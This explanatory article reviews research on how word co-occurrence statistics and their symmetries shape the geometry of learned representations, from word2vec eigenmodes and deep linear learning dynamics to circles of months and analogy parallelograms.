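# How data statistics and symmetries shape the geometry of learned representations

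## Representations, their shapes and the statistics of text

A representation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a neural network uses to encode a word, a token or some other input at one of its layers. Representation geometry is the arrangement of a set of these vectors, described by the distances and angles between them. For more than a decade, researchers have found this arrangement to be surprisingly orderly. Representations of the twelve months lie around a circle, those of years follow a curve, and those of king, queen, man and woman fall near the corners of a parallelogram. The networks learn these shapes from text alone, so much of the theory looks for their origin in how often words appear near one another and in regularities in those frequencies. For instance, how often two months appear in the same passage depends mostly on the gap between them and very little on which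 two months they are. This regularity is a symmetry because shifting both months along the calendar by the same number of months leaves the rate almost unchanged.

### How a word becomes a vector

Word embeddings are the simplest models in which the shapes appear. They assign one fixed vector to each word of a vocabulary. The best-known method is Skip-gram, part of the word2vec family, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues refined in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). The model keeps two vectors for every word, v for when the word stands at the centre of a short window of text and v′ for when it appears as a neighbour. Given a centre word i, the probability that the model assigns to a neighbour j is

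p(j | i) = exp(v′(j) · v(i)) / Σₖ exp(v′(k) · v(i)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training begins with random vectors and nudges them, window after window, so as to raise the probability of the neighbours that actually occur. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. Because the sum is expensive for a vocabulary of several hundred thousand words, Mikolov and colleagues replaced it with a cheaper exercise, negative sampling, in which the model only has to tell a true neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random. Either way the training signal consists of pairs of words, and their order within the window plays no part.

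A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and revises that vector through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens into later ones, so a word has a different representation at each layer and in each context. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) fed month names to a language model and found "May" out of place among the other months when it stood alone, since the word is also a verb. The distortion faded when "May" followed the words "The month of the year is". A word embedding has to represent both meanings with one vector, and the same researchers left May out when they computed the principal directions of the months in their embeddings.

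### Measuring an arrangement

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. The squared distance between a and b is a·a + b·b − 2a·b, so inner products determine distances. The Gram matrix, a table of all the inner products in a set of vectors, therefore determines their arrangement except for its orientation. For the months, this table has 12 rows and 12 columns, even if each vector has thousands of entries. Most theories of representation geometry are attempts to predict this table.

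Any symmetric table of this kind breaks down into eigenmodes. Each eigenmode is a pattern across the words (the eigenvector) with a strength (the eigenvalue). Take the words ski, snow, beach and surf, and suppose the inner product is +1 between words of the same season, including each word with itself, and −1 between words of different seasons. One pattern, (½, ½, −½, −½), with strength 4 reproduces the entire table. Multiplying the pattern by the square root of its strength gives ski and snow the coordinate +1 and beach and surf the coordinate −1. Real tables need many patterns, and each one adds a coordinate.

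The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most after their average is subtracted, the second is the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. The vectors' coordinates along these directions come from the eigenmodes of the centred Gram matrix. Nearly every published picture of a circle or a curve plots only two or three principal components, which can hide a good deal of structure. For example, Karkada and colleagues point out that a curve that looks like a plain open loop in two components shows ripples in three.

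A linear probe starts instead from a quantity the researcher chooses, such as latitude. It predicts that quantity with a weighted sum of a representation's entries, fitted on some examples and scored on others. The usual score, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for, and a perfect score is 1.

### The shapes that need explaining

In the embeddings of Mikolov and colleagues, subtracting the vector for Spain from that for Madrid and adding that for France gives a point closer to Paris than to any other word. The step from country to capital is nearly the same in both cases, so the four points form an approximate parallelogram. The famous example is king − man + woman ≈ queen. The regularity is far from perfect. On a test set of analogies, 300-dimensional vectors trained on about a billion words of news reached 61 per cent accuracy at best, and the scoring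 excluded the three words in each question as possible answers, which removes some of the most likely errors.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) brought circles to wide attention. The researchers searched two small open-weight language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and found one group for the days of the week and another for the months, each in calendar order around a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured something like intensity and set the circle's radius, so the shape may be better described as a cone.

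For weekdays, the evidence now favours seven separate states arranged in a circle over a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B "very early" on a day moved its representation towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after, as expected if the circle represented time itself. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the effect in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. When they moved a representation steadily around the ring at an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The response was smoother near the last layers.

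Quantities that do not wrap around tend to give open curves. Karkada and colleagues plotted the years 1700 to 2020 in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the open-weight model Gemma 2 2B, and found a bent, rippling curve in both. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. To predict where a line will break, the model has to track how many characters the line already holds. The average representations of the counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95 per cent of their variance, even though a linear probe reads the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the twisting is useful because a straight line would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for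 every count would take up too much room. Karkada and colleagues instead derive ripples from the statistics of text, and the two explanations may be compatible.

The last examples are maps. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the open-weight Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R² of 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for the United States and only 0.359 for New York City, whose landmarks are mostly obscure. Probes for the release dates of songs, films and books reached 0.885. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) studies the same places and release dates in the smallest Llama-2 model, using a method that fits curved shapes directly.

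It is less clear how much of the map is in the model and how much the probe constructs. If a model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could still estimate latitude fairly well by giving each country its own weight. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out whole countries when they fitted the probe. They measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing would score 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others but not in the right spot, and they call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the layout.

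### Co-occurrence, and how to measure it

The theories' measure of how strongly two words go together starts from the co-occurrence probability P(i,j), the probability that a pair of words drawn from the same context window is the pair i and j. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs up to 16 words apart in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000, and gave adjacent pairs 16 times the weight of pairs 16 words apart. Summing P(i,j) over all j gives P(i), which measures how common word i is.

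The co-occurrence probability P(i,j) mostly reflects how common the two words are. "France" often appears near "the", for example, largely because "the" is so common. Dividing P(i,j) by P(i)P(j), the probability expected by chance, removes this effect and gives the co-occurrence ratio. If one word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 2,000, the pair would have a probability of 1 in 2 million by chance. If its actual probability in the text is 1 in 1 million, the ratio is 2. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, write this ratio as M.

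Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. It is zero when they occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the logarithms of factors that multiply the ratio add in the PMI.

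Karkada and colleagues work with a close relative, the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*, which despite the notation is not the M of Korchinski and colleagues:

M*(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))).

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the observed and chance probabilities. In terms of the co-occurrence ratio r, the formula is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which is easy to compare with PMI.

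| Co-occurrence ratio | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | −2 | −∞ |
| 0.5 | −0.667 | −0.693 |
| 1 (chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 4.61 |

Near a ratio of 1 the two measures are almost identical. Since PMI = M* + M*³/12 + smaller terms, they differ substantially only for strong associations. The difference is about 4 per cent of the PMI at a ratio of 2 and nearly 30 per cent at a ratio of 10. M* has the practical advantage of always staying in the range from −2 to 2. In a large vocabulary, many pairs of words never occur together, so each has a PMI of minus infinity, and a least-squares fit to a table with such entries works poorly.

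M* links the text to the Gram matrix. Models like word2vec learn, to a good approximation, vectors whose inner products reproduce M* as closely as the number of dimensions allows. As in the ski and beach example above, their coordinates are the patterns of the table's strongest eigenmodes, each multiplied by the square root of its strength. A claim about which words occur together therefore implies a prediction about a shape. The match is imperfect because a Gram matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, while the M* of Wikipedia has about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their formulas usually get a shape's proportions right but not its overall size. Their proofs also cover only word embeddings. Similar shapes have been observed in large language models, but explaining them requires a separate argument.

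### Learning from a prompt, and inputs unlike the training data

Language models can also pick up a pattern from the prompt alone. If a prompt lists a few countries with their capitals and ends with the name of another country, the model will usually continue with the right city. This is in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change the model's predictions while its weights stay fixed. The model's representations can change too. In graph tracing, the prompt is a walk through a network whose nodes are named with ordinary words, and the model has to name a possible next step. Researchers have reported that the words' representations come to resemble the layout of the network, an effect called in-context geometry.

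Such prompts are one kind of out-of-distribution input, meaning an input whose structure the training data did not contain. Nearly every sentence is new, so a new sentence alone does not qualify. The term covers two situations. In the first, familiar words are related in unfamiliar ways. For example, "apple" and "sand" appear often in the training data, but never as neighbours on a grid that an experimenter has just drawn at random. In the second, the task itself is missing from training, as when the model must apply an arbitrary rule that the prompt defines and nobody has written down before. Both situations are hard to verify for a model trained on trillions of words, so experimenters usually rely on random assignment. Gupta and colleagues instead use "out-of-distribution" for internal vectors that no natural input produces, such as a point halfway between the vectors for Monday and Tuesday.

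### What divides researchers

Pair counts leave out grammar and everything that depends on three or more words at once, so it is reasonable to doubt that they can explain the geometry of a large model. It is also not obvious which counts produce that geometry. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months' embeddings still formed a circle, apparently because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information.

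A model may also contain a shape that it doesn't use. GPT-2 has the circles of days and months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar problems about months. Llama 3 8B solved 143 of the 144 month problems, and overwriting the circular part of a representation changed the answer in both that model and Mistral 7B. Gurnee and colleagues found similar evidence for the character counts. Deleting the six-dimensional space that holds them hurt the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. Such interventions are stronger evidence than a plot or a probe, but each is evidence only about a particular model doing a particular task.

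The widest disagreement concerns new inputs. If a model represents months in a circle because of how they occur in training text, that explanation doesn't directly apply to a grid that exists only in a prompt. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a language model may count co-occurrences within the prompt and process the counts much as a word embedding processes a corpus. This is a hypothesis that their theorems do not cover.

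## The case that networks learn the strongest correlations first

An embedding with 200 dimensions cannot exactly reproduce a table of 10,000 by 10,000 word pairs, so training has to leave most of the table out. The theory that training keeps the strongest eigenmodes came from research on how people and neural networks learn concepts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) developed it in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* for a small network that learns facts about animals and plants.

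### Two layers of weights

The network takes an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as being able to fly. A weight matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and a second matrix W₂ turns h into the predictions W₂W₁x. The network has no nonlinear step, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but using two changes how the network learns.

After each example, training adjusts both matrices slightly to reduce the squared error. If the adjustments are small enough, individual examples hardly matter, and learning depends on the average correlations between items and properties. These correlations form a table with a row for each property and a column for each item. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, much as a symmetric table splits into eigenmodes. Each mode pairs a pattern across items, v, with a pattern across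 properties, u, and has a strength, the singular value s. The item patterns are the eigenvectors of the items' Gram matrix (the inner products of their lists of properties), and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues, apart from a common scale.

Suppose that the weights start small and random and that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated. The modes then barely affect one another, and the strength a with which the network has learned a mode follows an equation of its own:

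τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is a constant that grows as the training steps shrink. From a starting strength a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

The strength follows an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially from near zero at a rate of 2s/τ and then levelling off at s. The factor a appears in the equation because the signal passes through both matrices and each learns in proportion to the strength of the other, so both learn slowly when they are close to zero. Growing from a small strength ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). Since the logarithm varies slowly, a mode with half the singular value takes roughly twice as long.

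With only one matrix, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and the learning time would be τ ln(s/ε), almost the same for every mode. So the order of learning comes from depth, not from gradual error correction alone.

### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The standard example has four items and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own. An item therefore has an inner product of 3 with itself, 2 with its partner and 1 with each item of the other kind:

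| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 7, 3, 1 and 1. The last column below applies the formula with a starting strength of 0.0001, the value Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations. They also multiply the whole table by a constant, which speeds up every mode without changing their order.

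| What the mode separates | Pattern across the four items | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all alike) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 7 | 2.65 | 1.9τ |
| Animals from plants | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 3 | 1.73 | 2.8τ |
| Canary from salmon | (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4.6τ |
| Oak from rose | (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 1 | 4.6τ |

The hidden representation of an item has one coordinate for each mode, equal to the item's entry in the pattern times √a (up to a rotation of the whole arrangement). The distances between items therefore change as the network learns each mode. At 3.5τ, partway through training, the network has learned 91 per cent of the animal–plant mode and only 10 per cent of the two finer ones. The items form two tight clusters, and the canary lies 2.9 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. By the end of training this ratio has fallen to 1.17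 and the items are four well-separated points.

The same arithmetic produces temporary mistakes. The correct value of "can fly" is 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon. At 3.5τ the network predicts 0.53 for the canary and 0.43 for the salmon, because it has learned that both are animals but has learned almost nothing that distinguishes them. The salmon's value started near zero and will return there once the network learns the third mode. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones, and they prove that the one-matrix network never makes them.

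They then replaced the toy table with a model of evolution in which each property passes down a family tree and has a small chance of changing at every branch. The modes correspond to the branches, and broader distinctions have larger singular values. The time to learn a level of the tree grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches at that level. Rogers and McClelland had reported the same sequence in *Semantic Cognition* (2004), where a simulated nonlinear network separated animals from plants before birds from fish. The comparison between the two results is only qualitative and is based on two plots.

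### Rings, clusters and other structures

The derivation does not require a tree. Saxe and colleagues also generated properties from other graphs, in which nearby items tended to share properties, and worked out the modes for each graph.

In the ring example, each of 20 items is linked only to its two neighbours. The similarity of two items then depends only on the distance between them around the ring, and the modes are waves of different frequencies (Fourier modes). If similarity falls with distance, the network learns the lowest-frequency waves first, so it places items in roughly the right region of the ring before it distinguishes neighbours. Items on a long chain behave in much the same way, and their first dimension encodes approximate position. For separate clusters, the network learns what the members of a cluster share before it learns what is specific to each member. A property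 such as sex, which cuts across the family tree, gets its own dimension spanning the branches.

In the theory, the order of learning depends on the singular values, and a category's breadth is only one influence on them, so broad categories don't always come first. In a regular tree, the eigenvalue for a category equals an item's total similarity to its own category minus its total similarity to a neighbouring one. For animals in the example, this is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3. If birds and fish had opposite properties, making their similarity negative, the eigenvalue for animals would fall and the one for birds against fish would rise. With a strong enough contrast, the network would learn the narrower distinction first. The researchers suggest this as a reason people often find categories like "bird" easier than either "animal" or "robin".

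Some categories are too weak for the network to find. Suppose a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties contains a category whose properties occur in 60 per cent of its members and 20 per cent of all other items. According to the theory for large tables, the network can detect this category only if the number of its items times the number of its properties exceeds the square root of 1,000 × 1,600, or about 1,265. A category of 40 items and 40 properties is above this threshold, at 1,600, but one of 30 items and 30 properties is below it, at 900, and the modes that the network learns have no overlap with it.

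A mode also depends on the whole table. When Saxe and colleagues gave the canary and the rose one extra property in common, such as bright colours, the finer modes reorganised to group canary with rose and salmon with oak, even though the salmon's own properties had not changed. Similarly, a word's position in the learned geometry can shift because of text in which it never appears.

### From properties to pairs of words

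Word2vec has the same two-layer form, with words as inputs and neighbouring words, instead of properties, as outputs. Researchers knew that its vectors would reproduce the PMI table exactly if they had enough dimensions, but not which approximation it learns when it has far fewer dimensions than words, as it always does in practice. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) answered this for a simplified version of the model.

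Let x be the inner product of the vectors for words i and j. Word2vec with negative sampling charges log(1 + exp(−x)) whenever the two words occur together and log(1 + exp(x)) whenever a random draw pairs them, so real co-occurrences push x up and random ones push it down. The first simplification replaces these functions with their approximations near x = 0. Apart from constants and a common factor, they become x²/4 − x and x²/4 + x. Now write p for P(i,j) and q for P(i)P(j). The pair's total contribution is

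p(x²/4 − x) + q(x²/4 + x) = ¼(p + q)(x − M*(i,j))² + a constant.

The loss for each pair is therefore lowest at x = M*(i,j), which explains the formula for M*. Each pair's contribution to the loss has a factor of p + q, which gives common pairs far more weight than rare ones. The second simplification divides out this factor. The third gives each word a single vector instead of two.

The remaining problem is a least-squares fit of the Gram matrix to M*, and a standard theorem gives the best solution in d dimensions. The coordinate of word i along the k-th dimension is vₖ(i)√λₖ, where λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue of M* and vₖ is its eigenvector. As before, the solution is unique only up to a rotation. The theorem requires the top d eigenvalues to be non-negative. In the researchers' Wikipedia table, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were non-negative, so a 200-dimensional embedding easily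 meets this condition.

Training fits the eigenmodes one at a time. The squared size of the embeddings along mode k rises from its initial value σₖ² to λₖ in a time of about (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/σₖ²), following the same S-shaped curve as in the animal network. Karkada and colleagues prove this for vectors that start out pointing along the eigenvectors. For a random start, they argue that the vectors line up with the eigenvectors while still tiny, after which the proven case applies. They drop some terms in this argument and leave a full proof to future work.

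An embedding with few dimensions that has finished training has the same geometry as one with many dimensions that was stopped early, because both contain only the first few eigenmodes.

To compare the simplified model with real word2vec, the researchers trained both on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional embeddings. They also computed embeddings directly, without training, from the eigenmodes of M* and from two versions of PMI. The second column of results gives the correlation with people's rankings of word pairs by similarity.

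| Embedding | Analogies correct | Agreement with human similarity rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Eigenmodes of M*, no training | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| PMI with negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

M* clearly does better on analogies. On similarity rankings it performs about as well as PMI with the negative values removed, which scored slightly higher on a second ranking test (0.690 against 0.683). The principal components give better evidence. In both trained models, the first component corresponds to personal names, the second to government and the third to geography, and the match continues past the tenth with small changes of order. By the hundredth, neither model gives a recognisable topic. The PMI embeddings put the early topics in a different order and then diverge from word2vec. Computing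 M* and its eigenmodes took about ten minutes on a home graphics card, while the benchmark models took 12 hours to train.

The order of learning also affects analogies. For pairs such as went and going, the difference between the two vectors lies mostly along a few strong eigenmodes, many of them related to history or change over time. As the model learns more modes, it first captures more of this shared difference, then adds noise that varies from pair to pair. The parallelograms get worse late in training, even though the number of correct answers may hold steady. Karkada and colleagues explain that the extra dimensions also push wrong answers further away, so the right word can remain the nearest one to a less accurate guess. Accuracy on analogies is therefore a poor measure of how close four words are to a parallelogram.

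### Next-token prediction

Language models learn to predict the next token by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that penalises giving the actual next token a low probability. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) greatly simplifies this task by assuming that training can set the vector for each context directly, whereas a real model computes that vector from the tokens in the context.

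Their table has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise, and they subtract each column's average from its entries. When training runs to its limit under a vanishingly small penalty on large weights, the word and context vectors grow without bound, but their directions converge. The resulting arrangement is very close to the one given by the singular value decomposition of this table, with each mode again scaled by the square root of its singular value. Earlier work proved the match for symmetric cases, but the evidence for other cases is experimental.

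The table leaves out frequencies. A word that follows a context once counts as much as one that follows it a thousand times, whereas M* measures how far each count departs from chance. The two results can both hold because they describe different models at different stages. The M* result uses an approximation that is most accurate while inner products are small. The next-token result describes a model that has trained for so long that its outputs are diverging. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, though models normally have fewer, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis list this as a limitation. It is hard to say which table is the better guide to a real language model partway between these extremes.

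The derivation of the order of learning uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. This makes the problem equivalent to the one that Saxe and colleagues solved, in which each mode appears at a time inversely proportional to its singular value. Under cross-entropy, the modes interact and nobody has solved the equations. Squared error approximates cross-entropy while the model's outputs are close to zero, so there is some reason to expect the same order early in training.

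Limited experiments support this. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By the 20th pass through the data, it separated animals from plants. Finer groups, such as things that live in water, emerged between the 40th and 200th passes. In a second test with two common and two rare classes, the model distinguished the common ones first.

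The modes were harder to interpret on slightly more natural text. With 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories or Wikipedia, most modes had no clear meaning on their own. Recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs or months, appeared when the researchers sorted words by their signs on the first five to seven modes together. They found similar groups in GPT-2, but took the modes from the model's own vectors because the full table required too much computation. This shows that GPT-2's vectors have interpretable structure but doesn't test whether that structure comes from the table.

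### Without the assumptions

Linearity is probably the least damaging assumption for word embeddings, because word2vec has no nonlinear layers and its only nonlinearity is in the loss. Karkada and colleagues tested their simplifications by adding them to ordinary word2vec one at a time, on a separate corpus of 41 million words. Approximating the loss hardly changed how the modes grew, except late in training, when the original loss lets the weights keep increasing. Removing the extra weight on common pairs mattered more, because this change makes the modes appear in separate steps. In ordinary word2vec the modes overlap and mix a little, but the strongest still come first, and the final embeddings are still close to the top eigenmodes of M*.

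Linearity is a serious restriction for deeper networks. *Make Haste Slowly*, a 2025 theory of networks with a simple nonlinearity, treats deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning, but notes that they can represent only linear mappings. Saxe and colleagues say that their network cannot account for anything that depends on context, which rules out much of what a language model does. So far, only the order of learning has been observed to carry over to nonlinear networks, in small experiments.

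Small initial weights affect the final geometry as well as the order in which correlations are learned. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every prediction unchanged but can stretch the hidden representations into a different shape. Training from small weights keeps Q close to a pure rotation, which preserves distances. Saxe and colleagues trained four networks on the canary data. The two that started with small weights ended with nearly identical Gram matrices, although their individual neurons differed. The two that started with large weights made the same predictions, but their Gram matrices did not match. The data statistics therefore determined the predictions of all four networks but the geometry of only the two that started small.

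Saxe and colleagues prove that the solution with the smallest total weights also restricts Q to a rotation, so a penalty on large weights, like the one in the next-token analysis, should have a similar effect. In the simplified word2vec, each word has one vector and the loss fits the inner products directly, so every solution that minimises the loss has the same geometry. Ordinary word2vec has two vectors per word and lacks this guarantee, but in practice its modes grew much as predicted, even from its standard, larger starting values.

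The last assumption is that inputs are uncorrelated. It holds for the four items because each has its own input unit. For words, it fails mainly because some are far more common than others, and the reweighting corrects for this. Word2vec also discards many occurrences of very common words, which partly corrects for the same imbalance and may be why the theory fits it so well. The next-token analysis satisfies the assumption by giving every context a free vector, so even two contexts that differ by one word start out unrelated. A real transformer computes the vectors for both contexts from the same weights, and its deeper layers receive heavily correlated inputs. No theorem here gives the order of learning in that case, including whether transformers learn short-range correlations before long-range ones.

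## The case that independent word attributes produce parallelograms

If training keeps the strongest eigenmodes of a co-occurrence table, the shape of an embedding depends on what those modes are. The theory of learning order does not require king, queen, man and woman to form a parallelogram. Korchinski and colleagues explain the parallelogram with an idea from psychology, where researchers have long described a word's meaning as a list of features. The features of a queen include being royal, female and a person. Their model assumes that each feature affects which words appear nearby, independently of the others.

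### From attributes to a table of ratios

In the model, a word is a list of d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1. If the only attributes are royalty and gender, man is (−1, −1), woman is (−1, +1), king is (+1, −1) and queen is (+1, +1). Every combination exists as a word, so the vocabulary has 2^d words.

The co-occurrence ratio of two words is a product of factors, one for each attribute. Each factor depends on the values that the two words have for that attribute:

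| | Other word has +1 | Other word has −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word has +1 | 1 + s | 1 − qs |
| Word has −1 | 1 − qs | 1 + q²s |

Here s is the strength of the attribute, from 0 (no effect) to 1. The number q accounts for one value being rarer than the other. If a word drawn from the text has the value +1 with probability p ≤ 1/2, then q = p/(1 − p). The factors have this form because a ratio to chance must average 1 over the whole text. When both values are equally common, q is 1, so a match contributes 1 + s and a mismatch 1 − s.

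Suppose that royalty has a strength of 0.6, gender has a strength of 0.4, and q is 1 for both. King and queen match on royalty but differ on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. The full table is:

| | Man | Woman | King | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2.24 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Woman | 0.96 | 2.24 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| King | 0.56 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 0.96 |
| Queen | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 2.24 |

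Mathematicians call such a table a Kronecker product. We can build it by replacing each entry in the 2 by 2 table for royalty with that entry times the whole 2 by 2 table for gender. We can add more attributes by repeating this step with their tables.

### The eigenmodes of the ratio

The eigenvectors of a Kronecker product can be built from those of its factors. Applying the full table to the product of a royalty eigenvector and a gender eigenvector gives a sum over words that splits into a sum over royalty times a sum over gender. The product is therefore an eigenvector of the full table, and its eigenvalue is the product of the two factors' eigenvalues.

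When q is 1, each 2 by 2 table has just two patterns. One gives both values of the attribute the same number and has eigenvalue 2. The other gives them opposite numbers and has eigenvalue 2s. A mode of the full table therefore ignores some attributes and contrasts the values of the rest, and its eigenvalue is 2^d times the strengths of the attributes it contrasts. The four words have four modes, in which every entry is +½ or −½:

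| Mode | Man | Woman | King | Queen | Eigenvalue for the ratio | Eigenvalue for PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 4 | −1.24 |
| Royalty | − | − | + | + | 2.4 | 2.77 |
| Gender | − | + | − | + | 1.6 | 1.69 |
| Royalty × gender | + | − | − | + | 0.96 | 0 |

If one value is rarer than the other and the strengths are small, the mode for a single attribute has an eigenvalue of about 2^(d−2) s(1 + q)². Korchinski and colleagues print the first factor as 2^−(d−2), but this must be a slip, because multiplying the eigenvalues in their equations gives 2^(d−2). The correct and printed factors are equal for two attributes, but for eight attributes the correct factor is 64 and the printed one is 1/64.

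As before, a word's coordinate along a mode is its entry in the pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue. In king − man + woman − queen, the constant, royalty and gender coordinates all cancel. On the fourth mode, king and woman have −½ while man and queen have +½, so the four terms add up to −2√0.96. The point king − man + woman is therefore 2√0.96, or about 1.96, away from queen.

This is a large error. The same point is only 1.60 from king and 1.83 from woman, so queen would be the answer only if the scoring excluded the words in the question, as it usually does. Without that exclusion, queen would be the nearest of the four words only if both strengths were below one-third.

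Leaving out the fourth mode makes the parallelogram exact. Leaving out the gender mode as well makes man coincide with woman and king with queen, so the analogy holds only trivially. An embedding built from the ratio therefore needs enough dimensions to represent every attribute but few enough to exclude the modes that combine them. This is possible if the strengths are small and nearly equal, since each combined mode then comes after the modes for all the single attributes. It fails when the strengths vary widely. With strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mode that combines the first two attributes has an eigenvalue proportional to 0.72, so it enters the embedding before the mode for the third.

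### What the logarithm changes

Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns the product of factors into a sum, so the PMI of two words is a sum of terms that each involve one attribute. The rows for king and man in the PMI table have the same gender terms, so they differ only in their royalty terms. In each column, the rows for queen and woman differ by the same amount as those for king and man. Because a word's vector is a linear function of its row, the vector for king minus the vector for man equals the vector for queen minus the vector for woman.

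Korchinski and colleagues write this out in full. If a and b are the two words' values for an attribute, the logarithm of the factor has the form

δ + η(a + b) + γab,

where δ, η and γ depend on s and q. Three coefficients are always enough because the table of factors has only three different entries. Summing over the attributes gives a table with at most d + 1 modes. Each mode is a constant plus a weighted sum of the attributes, which makes the embeddings affine in the attributes. The parallelogram therefore closes for any strengths, equal or unequal, and however rare one of the values is.

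In the worked example, the royalty mode has an eigenvalue of 2.77, the gender mode has 1.69, and the mode that spoiled the analogy has exactly 0. The constant mode has a negative eigenvalue, −1.24, which no embedding can reproduce, but this mode is the same for all four words and so cancels in every difference between them. The royalty and gender modes place the words at the corners of a rectangle measuring 1.67 by 1.30.

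Karkada and colleagues showed that word2vec-like models learn M* instead of PMI. For these four words, M* gives something fairly close to a parallelogram. Its fourth eigenvalue is 0.14, so king − man + woman is 0.76 away from queen. It is 1.27 away from king, which makes queen the nearest word.

### Dimension, and ratio against PMI

Korchinski and colleagues checked these predictions on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They built embeddings of many sizes directly from the eigenmodes and scored them on the analogy set of Mikolov and colleagues. The set has 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as singular and plural nouns or countries and nationalities. An analogy counted as solved if its fourth word was the closest to the predicted point.

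Analogies began to work with few dimensions, though some families of analogies needed more than others. Accuracy was higher for PMI than for the ratio and levelled off with more dimensions. The model behaves similarly in simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strength. PMI embeddings solved every analogy with eight or more dimensions, while embeddings built from the ratio never became fully reliable and got worse at high dimensions.

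The simulations also confirm that the ratio is delicate. When all eight strengths were within a fraction of a per cent of one another, ratio embeddings had perfect accuracy at 9 dimensions, which hold the constant mode and the eight attributes, and at 37, which add all 28 pairs of attributes. Accuracy dropped between such sizes. The pair modes bend the parallelogram, but a complete set also pushes the wrong answers further away.

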